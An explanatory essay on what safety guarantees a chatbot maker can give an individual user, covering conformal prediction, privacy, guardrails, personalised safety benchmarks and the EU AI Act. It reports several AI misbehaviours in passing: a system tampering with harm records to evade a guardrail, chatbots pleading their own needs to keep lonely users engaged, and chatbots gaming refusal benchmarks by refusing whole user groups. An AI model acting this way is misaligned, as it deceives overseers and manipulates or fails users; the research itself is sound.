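An interval with correct coverage can still be wrong for everyone the chatbot harms. Suppose 90% of people stay well without the chatbot and 92% stay well with it. Then 10% become unwell without it and 8% with it, so the outcome can differ for at most 18% of people. The statement "The chatbot makes no difference to you" would therefore be true for at least 82% of people. The maker could send it to every user as an 80% interval for their individual effect, and the coverage would be correct. But the statement would be false for everyone the chatbot harmed, who could be as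 many as 8% of people.

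## What a safety guarantee can promise to one person

Like that 80% interval, a safety guarantee can be correct across all users and still fail some of them completely. Suppose the maker adds a filter to catch dangerous replies, such as ones that encourage self-harm, and guarantees that it misses at most 1% of them. If every user would get the same number of dangerous replies without the filter, it could meet that guarantee by missing 1% of them for each user. It could also meet it by missing none for 99% of users and all of them for the other 1%, perhaps because those users write in a dialect that it handles badly.

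An average guarantee limits the failure rate over a whole population of cases. A conditional guarantee limits it among cases with given characteristics, such as users who write in that dialect. The filter meets the average guarantee in both situations but breaks the conditional one in the second. Dana would like a guarantee conditional on everything the maker has recorded about her.

### Conformal prediction

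In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower her blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 points. Ranges that are right for 95% of patients on average could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for more than 95% of older patients.

Conformal prediction turns the forecasts of almost any model into ranges with a guarantee that holds on average. Lei and Candès used it to build their intervals for individual effects. Suppose the maker wants to predict users' wellbeing in a year on a scale from 0 to 100. The simplest version has four steps.

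1. Fit a model to some of the past users.
2. Use it to predict the scores of 99 other past users, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the 99 errors and find the 95th smallest. Say it is 15 points.
4. For a new user, give a range of 15 points either side of the model's prediction.

The new user's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case her score falls inside the range. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, though a bad model will give wide ranges. But the new user must be like another draw from the same population, which is doubtful if the maker has updated the chatbot since collecting the past users' scores. The 95% is also an average over the possible sets of 99 users the maker could have tested.

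### Why a guarantee can't cover every exact record

When at least one characteristic is continuous, such as the exact time a user spends on the chatbot, no method can give a useful guarantee for every exact set of characteristics without assumptions about the population. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. If the ranges have to be right 95% of the time at each exact value in any population, and scores have no upper or lower limit, the ranges must be infinitely long on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version that also covers limited scales, in which every conceivable outcome must be in a person's range with a probability of at least 95%.

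This is because no past user had exactly Dana's characteristics. A population could be identical to the real one, except that everyone whose record nearly matches Dana's ends the year with a score of 3. The maker's data would almost certainly look the same in both populations. The guarantee has to hold in the imagined population, so Dana's range there must include 3 at least 95% of the time. A method given the same data in the real population must include 3 there too. The same argument works for a score of 97, or any other, so Dana's range has to stretch from 3 to 97 at least 90% of the time.

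The argument works equally well against a claim of "below 1%". In another imagined population, everyone whose record is identical or nearly identical to Dana's becomes depressed. A method that gives correct upper limits on risk 95% of the time, for every record and every population, must therefore set Dana's limit at 100% at least 95% of the time.

This impossibility extends beyond conformal prediction. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for estimates of the average or median outcome among people with exactly the same record. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility in a different way.

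The maker can avoid this problem by recording less. If it records only age in years and whether a user lives alone, many users will share Dana's record, and the maker can check the ranges on them. It can also make an assumption, such as that people with nearly identical records have similar prospects. With enough data, the ranges will then be approximately right for each record. But Dana would have to trust that nothing unusual happens to people whose records are very close to hers, which is what she wanted to learn from the guarantee.

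### Guarantees for groups

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, that the ranges are right 95% of the time in every group containing at least 10% of patients. A doctor can meet it with ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the errors fall in a single group with 10% of the patients, only 5% of that group's ranges are wrong. But the ranges may have to be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method does better.

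An average guarantee would have to be extremely strict to protect every user. If the chatbot has 100 million users who each have 500 conversations a year, the guarantee keeps every user's failure rate at or below 1% only if it allows no more than five failures a year across all 50 billion conversations. If it allowed six, all six could happen to Dana, and her failure rate would exceed 1%.

Guarantees become more practical when they have to cover only a fixed list of groups, or only groups of people who resemble each other. How practical they are then depends on how complicated the collection of groups is. For a short list, the maker can carry out the four steps separately in each group. It needs at least 19 test users per group for ranges that are right 95% of the time, and at least 99 for 99%. If Dana belongs to several groups, the maker can calculate a range for each and give her the widest.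 As with multicalibration, though, that range is not guaranteed to be right at the promised rate among the people who belong to all of those groups at once.

### Limiting counterfactual harm on average

A limit on counterfactual harm can be an average guarantee too. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that gives an expert a shortlist of answers and requires her to choose from it. For example, a doctor might have to pick a diagnosis from a list of likely skin conditions. Shortlists can make experts more accurate on average, but the software does harm whenever an expert would have been right on her own and is wrong with the shortlist.

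To measure this, Straitouri and colleagues assume that shortening a list never turns a right choice into a wrong one, provided the correct answer stays on it. The software then does harm only when the doctor would have been right alone and the shortlist omits the correct answer. Researchers can count such cases from diagnoses that doctors made without the software, so no patient has to be exposed to it. But no experiment can verify the assumption, because a doctor can't diagnose the same patient for the first time with both the full list and the shortlist. Straitouri and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption about success rates, which experiments can check. It gives only a range for the harm, and in their tests the range was often wide.

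They then choose how short the lists may be. If k of n test cases would be harmful, the setting is acceptable when (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the chosen limit. For example, with 999 test cases and a limit of 1%, at most nine may be harmful.

Straitouri and colleagues tried this on data from 145 people who had sorted blurry photographs into 16 categories. At one level of distortion, people were right about 77% of the time without help. Every setting that removed options did some harm, and the settings with the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm.

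A setting that respects the limit could still be disastrous for a few patients. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare condition that their doctors would always recognise, but the software never puts it on the shortlist. The software then harms all of them, and if it harms nobody else, it meets the 1% limit exactly. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that controlling average harm may lead to large disparities between demographic groups.

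### When there are too many groups to check

A longer list of groups lets the maker give Dana a guarantee that fits her better, but the maker must also check more groups. The problem is acute for models that use personal attributes, because these can improve predictions on average while making them worse for some people. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) cites a sleep apnoea model that became more accurate overall when it used age and sex, but made more errors for older women and younger men. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) proposes as a minimum standard that every group should get more accurate predictions than it would from a model that ignores its attributes.

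Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, work out when a test can establish this. The test has to distinguish a model that improves accuracy by at least ε in every group from a model that reduces it in at least one. It can make two mistakes, passing a model that harms a group or failing a model that helps them all. If there are d groups of m people each, then in the worst case the rates of the two mistakes add up to at least

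1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d.

A coin toss would give 100%. (The paper describes this quantity as the average of the two rates, but a coin toss keeps the average at 50%, so it must be the sum.)

Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and halves their size. With data on 8 billion people, roughly everyone on Earth, and a gain of one percentage point, the minimum is 13% for 18 attributes and 97% for 19. With 50,000 people, which is more typical of medicine, it reaches 53% at four attributes, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues put the limit at three. Multicalibration can handle millions of groups because it requires each to be large.

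Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that each group should contain more people than there are groups. The rule is too lenient for gains this small. Four attributes divide 50,000 people into 16 groups of 3,125. This easily satisfies the rule, but the test is still unreliable.

These are worst cases, and assumptions about the population can give better results. Checking one group chosen in advance is also much easier than certifying that no group loses. But the formula assumes that all groups are the same size, which Cornelis and colleagues call unrealistic. They extend the analysis to unequal groups and other kinds of outcome, and find real datasets on which no test could reliably show whether every group gains.

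### Differential privacy

Some promises do reach each person, whatever groups she belongs to. Suppose the maker plans to publish statistics about its users' mental health, and Dana worries that her insurer will use them to raise her premium. Differential privacy limits how much she can increase that risk by contributing her data. A method of publishing statistics satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

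P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S).

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. So if the published statistics would have a 1% chance of leading to a higher premium without Dana's data, they have at most about a 1.11% chance with it.

The maker can promise this because it creates the randomness itself. To publish the number of users who have had depression, it adds a random integer to the true count. Zero is the most likely integer, and the probability falls by a factor of e^0.1 with each step away from zero in either direction. Dana's data can change the true count by at most one, so it can make any published figure at most e^0.1 times as likely. The published figure is typically wrong by about ten people, which hardly matters in a count of thousands.

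This promise compares what happens to a person with what would have happened to her under a fixed baseline, in which her data is left out. Unlike the fraction harmed, it doesn't depend on untestable assumptions about how her two outcomes are related, because it compares only their probabilities. It limits the ratio between the two risks, so nobody needs to know that the first one is 1%.

The guarantee doesn't cover harm from general patterns in the data. If the statistics show that people who use the chatbot in the evenings are more likely to become depressed, the insurer may charge all evening users more, including Dana, but it would have done so even without her data. Near and Darais (2023) make this point in the draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised in 2025. They also warn that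 a leak of the raw data would nullify the guarantee.

Dana should also ask how often the maker publishes and what counts as one person's data. Epsilons add up, so ten sets of statistics with an epsilon of 0.1 each could raise a 1% risk to 2.7%. If the guarantee covers each conversation separately instead of everything a user has said, her 500 conversations have a combined epsilon of 50, which is too large to give her any meaningful protection. According to NIST, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, but a lack of standards makes it harder to use well.

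### Limits on what a system does

A maker can also make a promise about the system's behaviour, not about what happens to the user. Suppose a hospital's infusion pump has software that should never deliver more than 4 milligrams of a drug in an hour. If engineers prove that no sequence of button presses or sensor readings can make the pump exceed this limit, the limit holds for every patient, and nobody has to estimate a probability for any of them. Testing the pump on a sample of patients would support only an average guarantee. The proof assumes that the hardware works as the engineers modelled it.

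But a maximum dose alone doesn't guarantee safety, because 4 milligrams could be too much for a child or somebody with kidney disease. To conclude that the pump is safe for a particular patient, her doctor also has to know that she can tolerate that dose.

Similarly, a chatbot's maker could guarantee that no user can talk to it for more than an hour a day. The maker could not give the same guarantee that the chatbot never makes anyone lonelier, because nobody knows how to specify in code which conversations do that. Dana would have to decide whether an hour a day is safe for her.

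### The hypothetical person

Safety engineers who set such limits must decide whom the limits should protect. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains its method in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It usually assesses a hypothetical person who stands in some fixed relation to the hazard, rather than every exposed person. For chemicals that cause harm after long exposure, this is often someone in good health who works exactly forty hours a week.

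Assessors may need several hypothetical people to cover one hazard. For a nuclear plant, these might include a child who never leaves the nearest house, someone who regularly eats the largest plausible amount of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges, and someone who stays in the most dangerous spot throughout an accidental release in the worst weather. An assessor who finds the risk acceptable for all of them can expect it to be lower for real neighbours, who leave the house, eat other foods and would move away from a release.

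HSE says it works this way partly because individual assessments would take a great deal of effort and would be hard to draw general lessons from. The approach also prevents an employer from excusing a dangerous process by replacing its workers every few weeks so that each has little exposure. Similarly, HSE expects a machine to have a guard however briefly anyone uses it.

Using a hypothetical user avoids the reference class problem because she has only the characteristics the assessor gives her, while Dana has indefinitely many. For example, a maker might describe someone who lives alone, has had depression before and talks to the chatbot for four hours every night. The risk to that user is the rate of harm among people who fit the description, and there are no further facts about her that could change it.

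Dana can then compare herself with the description. If she talks for one hour and has never been depressed, she may conclude that her risk is lower. That is reasonable only if more use and past depression increase the danger, and if the description leaves out nothing that makes her more vulnerable. HSE therefore requires assessors to check whether the people actually exposed fit the profile, and says that stricter measures may be necessary if the existing ones don't protect them. This check is harder for chatbots than for radiation, because physicists know that a neighbour gets a smaller dose further from the plant, but nobody has established which kind of user a chatbot is most likely to harm.

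### A limit for each context

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks every action just before an AI system takes it. The guardrail calculates an upper limit on the probability that the action will cause harm in the current context, and blocks the action if that limit is too high. For a companion chatbot, the context might be Dana's conversation so far and the action a draft reply.

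They explain the idea with a committee whose members have different theories about the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine members put the probability of harm at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 40%. The average is about 4%, which is much too low if the tenth member is right. The highest forecast can't be too low, because the member with the correct theory is on the committee.

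In the full method, the system starts with a probability for each theory and updates it as data come in. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The limit is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the starting probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the limit in any context.

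This is the kind of conditional guarantee that conformal prediction can't provide. It depends on the additional assumption that the true theory is on the list from the start, with a probability above zero. A population in which people almost exactly like Dana react extraordinarily matters only if a theory on the list describes it.

The assumption is demanding, because nobody knows the true theory's starting probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 and the maker wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. A theory can then rule out a reply even if the more probable theories are together almost 20,000 times as probable as that theory.

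Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game. A system chose one of ten actions on each of up to 25 turns, and the game exploded if a reward was too high. When α was small, the guardrail prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action. When α was large, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail's upper limit on the risk was usually too low for actions with a 50% chance of causing one. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory often failed if it allowed any action with up to a 10% risk, since 25 actions at 10% risk would cause an explosion 93% of the time. Limiting the risk to 0.002% per conversation would keep Dana's risk from 500 conversations below 1% a year.

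The guardrail also needs someone to specify what counts as harm, and it needs data about that harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system might learn to interfere with the records so that they don't show harm that occurred. Even without interference, a chatbot maker's records will miss some harm, because many users who become depressed will never tell the company. The limit also applies to a context, which may not describe the whole person. If the context contains only tonight's conversation, Dana gets the same limit as anyone else who typed the same words.

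## What tests of user-specific safety and alignment show

Two people who type the same words may need different answers, so some tests of chatbot safety describe the person who is asking. In one example from the benchmark U-SafeBench, a user asks how much of the sleeping drug zolpidem would be dangerous to take. The benchmark treats a direct answer as harmless for most people but unsafe for somebody with depression. In, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*) call this user-specific safety, but they define it in terms of groups: a user-specific unsafe response is one that is safe for the general population but causes risks to "a particular group of users".

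Each user in U-SafeBench is a short text profile giving a medical condition or a criminal record, such as pregnancy, alcohol use disorder or arson. The benchmark pairs 157 profiles with 1,507 requests classified as harmful when they come from that kind of user. A model's safety score is the percentage of these requests it refuses. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each reply as a refusal or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators in 92 of 100 sampled cases. The 18 models tested, which newer ones have since replaced, refused 18.6% of the requests on average, and the best refused 63.8%.

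The score measures how often a model refuses rather than actual harm, since nobody received these replies. A refusal also isn't always the safer reply. For example, someone with depression might ask about zolpidem because she takes it and fears an accidental overdose.

To catch models that refuse everything, U-SafeBench includes 429 requests that a model should answer. These are requests from the harmful set paired with a new user profile, such as a healthy man with no criminal record. A chatbot could therefore get a perfect score by refusing every request from anyone with a listed condition and answering everybody else. U-SafeBench wouldn't detect that this chatbot refuses even harmless requests, such as a person with depression asking for a soup recipe.

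### Fuller descriptions of the user

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) used more detailed profiles. They asked people with experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, and to fill in 14 characteristics for each, such as income and debts. They put general questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without seeing the client's profile and once with it.

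Without the profile, answers scored about 5 ("safe"). With it, they scored 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability but only 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for those with high vulnerability. For clients with medium vulnerability, scores for health answers fell by about a point, while scores for financial answers hardly changed.

Real users might tell the chatbot about their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues also added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. For highly vulnerable clients, the score with the profile rose from 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point below the score without the profile.

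An evaluator who knows nothing about a user will plausibly miss some dangers to her. The size of the two-point drop is harder to interpret. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's scores against expert judgments. They also asked o3 how likely and how severe harm would be, not how much difference the answer would make. A client with a chronic illness, heavy debts and no friends may be likely to have a bad year whatever a chatbot tells her, so some of the drop may reflect her situation and not the advice.

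In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead varied what the chatbot knew about the user. Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios drawn from Reddit posts and synthetic examples. Each combines a question with a profile of up to ten attributes, such as age, profession and emotional state. The evaluators, which included GPT-4o, always had the profile. When the chatbots had it too, their average score rose from 2.79 to 4.00 out of 5. Part of this improvement comes from how PENGUIN defines safety, because one of its three scales measures how well an answer fits the user's circumstances, and a chatbot that doesn't know those circumstances can hardly do well on it.

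Wu, Sun and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented example in which two users ask, "Is it selfish to just want everything to stop sometimes?" One is 27 and joking about work, and the other is 19 and considering suicide. Both get the same sympathetic reply, which comforts the first user, but the second goes on to take his own life.

### A profile is a reference class

The profile "aged 18 to 24, divorced, unemployed and chronically ill" describes a reference class that many people belong to, even though it reads like a description of one person. If each of PENGUIN's ten attributes had four possible values, there would be about a million possible profiles, and a billion users would average about a thousand per profile. Those thousand people could still differ in whether they have a sister who phones every evening or nobody at all. A chatbot that did well on Dana's profile would have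 done well on a description that she shares with all of them.

The evaluator reads each profile and judges what might happen to such a person. Nobody has counted outcomes among the real people who fit these profiles, so the score isn't even a group frequency, like the one an insurer could get by counting how many members of Dana's group died last year.

The choice of attributes matters here, as it does for any reference class. Wu, Sun and colleagues tested a chatbot that could learn only three of the ten attributes, which leaves 120 possible combinations. The scores depended heavily on which three it learned, and the best three varied between scenarios. They therefore built a system that chooses what to ask each user and needs 2.7 questions on average. It could still fail to ask Dana about whatever made her vulnerable.

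Benchmark designers may also choose profiles because they are dangerous. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended PENGUIN's approach to questions about photographs in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*. For each question, they told a language model to invent a user who would "maximize the risk" of a generic answer. If the photograph shows peanuts and the question is about food, the invented user must have a severe nut allergy. None of the eight models they tested scored above 2.6 out of 5 in any area when it couldn't see the profile. Choosing profiles this way is good for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate doesn't measure any real user's risk. If 1 in 100 people who asked about the peanut photograph had a severe nut allergy, a reply that was dangerous for every user in the benchmark would be dangerous for 1% of real users.

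Sometimes a test doesn't need to predict what will happen to the user, because she has said what she wants to avoid. In *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study systems that recommend films and games. For films, a language model reads a request from Reddit and infers which of 20 sensitivities the person has, such as an aversion to gore. The researchers then look up each recommended film in databases of content warnings. If Dana asks for a film without needles and the system recommends one with needles, it has broken her rule whether or not the film upsets her. That is a definite fact about what the system did for Dana, provided the language model understood her request and the database is right.

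### Conversations with simulated users

Some researchers have a language model play the user, because a written profile can't reply. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 characters by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or asking for help with a risky plan. Each character had three conversations of up to ten exchanges with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The researchers instructed the model playing the user to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. Another model scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

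Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, GPT-5 averaged 3.02, and Grok 4 scored highest. Claude models also played the users and did the scoring, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still averaged only 1.9 when GPT-5 did both instead. Scores were highest for characters with psychosis or mania and tended to rise as conversations went on, which a test of single replies would miss.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also asked 27 clinicians to rate individual replies. The correlation between a clinician's ratings and the model's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians (1 would be perfect agreement). They conclude that the model is at least as reliable as another clinician. But the low correlation between clinicians also means that experts often disagree about how worrying the same exchange is.

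Researchers can restart a conversation with a simulated user from the same point, which they can't do with Dana. In 482 cases, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let both the original and edited conversations continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning in the edited version, and the difference lasted for the five later exchanges they examined.

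This resembles the comparison that the counterfactual account of harm requires, but it measures only what the chatbot writes next, because a simulated user can't become depressed. Weilnhammer and colleagues caution that their characters are not calibrated copies of real patients, and that they didn't design the method for "individual-level risk prediction".

### Measuring the replies instead

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft argue that psychological harm depends on a person's circumstances and can develop over many conversations, so a company can't detect it in a single reply. Instead of trying to measure harm to each user, they suggest monitoring chatbots for eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to it. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. In the others, it appeals to its own needs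 to keep the user talking, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises to agree with the user whatever happens, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

To build a detector, the researchers generated 47,062 chatbot replies and had language models label them for all eight behaviours, which produced 373,873 usable labels. One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with about 92%. In the best detector, a classifier that needs little computing power picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then confirms or rejects them. Averaged across the behaviours, 86% of its detections were correct and it found 76% of the instances in replies labelled by the human annotator. It did less well on excerpts from conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot like Dana's, where about 76% of its detections were correct, although that estimate comes from a small sample.

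Such a detector provides information about Dana's own conversations, which none of the profiles do. The maker could use it to count how often the chatbot told her last year that it would be lonely without her. Apart from the detector's mistakes, that count doesn't depend on which group she belongs to or on how her year would have gone without the chatbot.

But the number doesn't show whether those replies were bad for Dana. Akpinar and colleagues warn that detections "are not evidence of harm to any individual user", and leave it to future work to connect them with what happens to users. That connection may be weak for some behaviours. In the randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues, making a chatbot act more as if it wanted a relationship with the user had almost no average effect on emotional health. Dana could also be harmed by replies that show none of the eight behaviours, such as bad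 advice about medication.

### Learning one user's preferences

Companies may also say that a chatbot is aligned with a particular user, meaning that it gives the replies she prefers. They can train it to do this with a reward model, which scores replies and learns from people's choices between pairs of them. If everyone shares one reward model, opposing preferences cancel out. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. The shared model scores the two replies about equally and satisfies neither user.

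A personalised reward model has to score replies specifically for Dana, but she will never make enough choices to teach it everything about what makes a reply good, so it also has to learn from other people's choices. The simplest way to do this is to group her with similar users. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) describes an experiment that divided 21 people into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a single shared model and 50% for random guessing.

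A more flexible method learns from everybody's choices a small number of qualities in which replies differ, and then learns how much each user cares about each quality. If f₁ to f_K measure the qualities of a reply, and w₁ to w_K are Dana's weights, the reply's score for her is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K.

Suppose there are only two qualities, warmth and length, and Dana's weights are 2 for warmth and −1 for length. A reply that is one unit warmer and one unit longer than another scores 2 − 1 = 1 point more. The usual formula turns a difference of d points into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d), so the model predicts that she will choose the warmer reply 73% of the time. It had to learn only two numbers about Dana. Everything it knows about what makes a reply warm came from all the users together. (In practice, the qualities a model learns often don't have such obvious names.)

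Researchers can check whether Dana's weights describe her by leaving some of her choices out when they fit the model. They then predict those choices separately with her own weights, a randomly chosen stranger's weights, and a single set of weights for everyone. If her own weights predict no better than the stranger's, the personal part of the model has learned nothing useful about her.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran this test on two large collections of real choices, PRISM and Community Alignment. In both, users' own weights did about as well as a stranger's, on average. The 200 users they studied from Community Alignment had typically made about 225 choices each, yet removing the personal part of the model changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users, personalising the model after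 five choices made it 1.2 points less accurate than treating them like everyone else. The shared weights were about 3 points more accurate than the original reward model, so the benefit came from learning what users had in common.

The method can find individual preferences when they are strong enough. Among artificial users with very different tastes, a user's own weights beat a stranger's by 40 points. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data, personal weights predicted 88% of choices and shared weights only 57%. Real preferences may be weaker, or may concern features of replies that the model doesn't represent well, so Eldagla and colleagues don't conclude that users lack individual preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that information about the user can help predict her preferences, but that whether a reward model benefits depends on the underlying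 language model.

Even a test on a user's own hidden choices can mislead. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for LoRe, an earlier personalisation method, added extra brackets and quotation marks to rejected replies, so a model could recognise them without learning anything about preferences. When they corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy on hidden choices fell from about 98% to 59%.

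### Why a preference is easier to test than a grave harm

These results are averages across users, but Dana could run the test on herself. Suppose her personal model and the shared model make different predictions for a fifth of her choices, and the personal model is right in 80% of those cases. She would need about 100 choices for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the personal model were right in only 60% of those cases, she would need about 1,000 choices, or two in each of the 500 conversations she has in a year. Her tastes might change afterwards, but the test would address a claim about Dana herself that her own choices could refute.

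She can't test a claim about depression this way. She can compare two replies before choosing one, but she can't see how her year would have gone otherwise. If the model predicts her choice wrongly, she loses little and can choose again a minute later, but she learns only once a year whether she has had an episode in the past twelve months. Even if her yearly risk stayed the same and one year didn't affect the next, she would need about 300 years without an episode to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1%.

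A test of Dana's preferences can't replace a test for harm either. If she is lonely, she may reliably choose the reply that begs her to stay. A reward model that learned this would predict her choices better, but a chatbot trained with that model would produce more of the replies that Microsoft's detector is designed to detect.

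## How the law asks whether a system harms a particular person

If Dana sues the chatbot's maker and doesn't settle, the court has to decide who wins, even if philosophers haven't agreed on what an individual risk is. The court asks what caused an injury that has already happened. A regulator considers harm that might happen and has to decide whether the maker may offer the chatbot at all.

### What the EU AI Act bans

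Article 3(2) of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and causes or is "reasonably likely to cause" significant harm to them or to others. Article 5(1)(b) applies the same "reasonably likely" standard to systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

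Article 5(1)(a) therefore requires a counterfactual comparison for the decision, while the harm only has to be likely. An authority would have to ask what Dana would have decided without the manipulation, but it wouldn't have to wait until she became ill.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording. The amending regulation, published on the legal database EUR-Lex, added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. To apply these bans, an authority checks what the system generates and whether the person consented, and doesn't have to estimate a probability of harm. If the provider didn't intend such images, the authority also asks whether they were a foreseeable and reproducible result and whether the safeguards were adequate.

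*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* is the fullest official explanation of the older bans. To decide whether harm is "reasonably likely", the European Commission asks whether there is a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm, whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent it. The Commission gives no percentage, and its test is closer to judging whether the company took due care than to measuring a person's risk.

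The Commission's main test concerns an "average" individual in the group the system targets. The Commission borrows this test from consumer law, where the average consumer is not a statistical figure and nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of customers were misled. Like the hypothetical people in British safety assessments, the average individual has only the characteristics an assessor gives her. But the Commission lets authorities consider specific individuals instead when the average is hard to apply, for example because the manipulation is personalised. A companion chatbot adapts to each user, so this exception could easily become the usual approach.

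One of the Commission's examples is a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise to excess without rest or water. The ban applies if the company can reasonably expect "certain users" to follow advice they otherwise wouldn't have followed and suffer something like a heart attack. Nobody has to identify those users in advance or calculate a probability for each one. Another example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour.

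The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found a year later that no authority had announced any enforcement.

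Companion chatbots may also fall outside the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include assessing and managing risk. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concludes that most self-help chatbots fit none of the listed high-risk uses, with exceptions such as chatbots that recognise emotions. The Commission decided to monitor companion and mental-support chatbots before proposing any change. So if neither the bans nor the high-risk list covers Dana's chatbot, the Act may never require its maker to estimate her risk.

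### One harm in a million conversations

A company that has to estimate a risk can choose to state it per conversation or per year, which gives a much higher figure. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall note that the European Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk.

Suppose one conversation in a million harms the user, and a chatbot has 100 million users who each have 2,000 conversations a year. By the calculation used earlier for Dana's 500 conversations, each user's risk over the year is about 0.2%, so the chatbot harms about 200,000 people a year. It would be true both for the maker to advertise a risk of 0.0001% per conversation and for a critic to say that the chatbot is almost certain to harm somebody this year.

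The 0.2% figure rests on the assumptions that every user has the same number of conversations, that each conversation is equally dangerous for everyone, and that harm in one conversation doesn't make harm in another more likely. Suppose instead that all the harm falls on 1% of users, for whom one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Their yearly risk is about 18% and everyone else's is zero. The chatbot still harms about 181,000 people, but 0.2% is wrong for every user. If harmful conversations came in runs of ten with the same person, the number of people harmed would fall to about 20,000.

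The calculation also assumes that a single conversation can do the harm. Gil Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly but do serious damage together. If Dana's depression builds up over months, a reviewer might find no single conversation harmful, and the maker's calculation would then give zero.

Gil Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when companies choose the interpretation of probability that suits them. They point out that a maker who equates probability with observed frequency has a reason to collect little data, because a harm that nobody has observed gets a probability of zero. For example, if a maker reviews 10,000 conversations and finds no harm, the observed rate is zero, but the data are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a user who has 2,000 independent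 conversations in a year would have a 45% chance of being harmed. The maker could use the same review to report that user's risk as either 0% or "up to 45%". Gil Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would at least make the choice visible.

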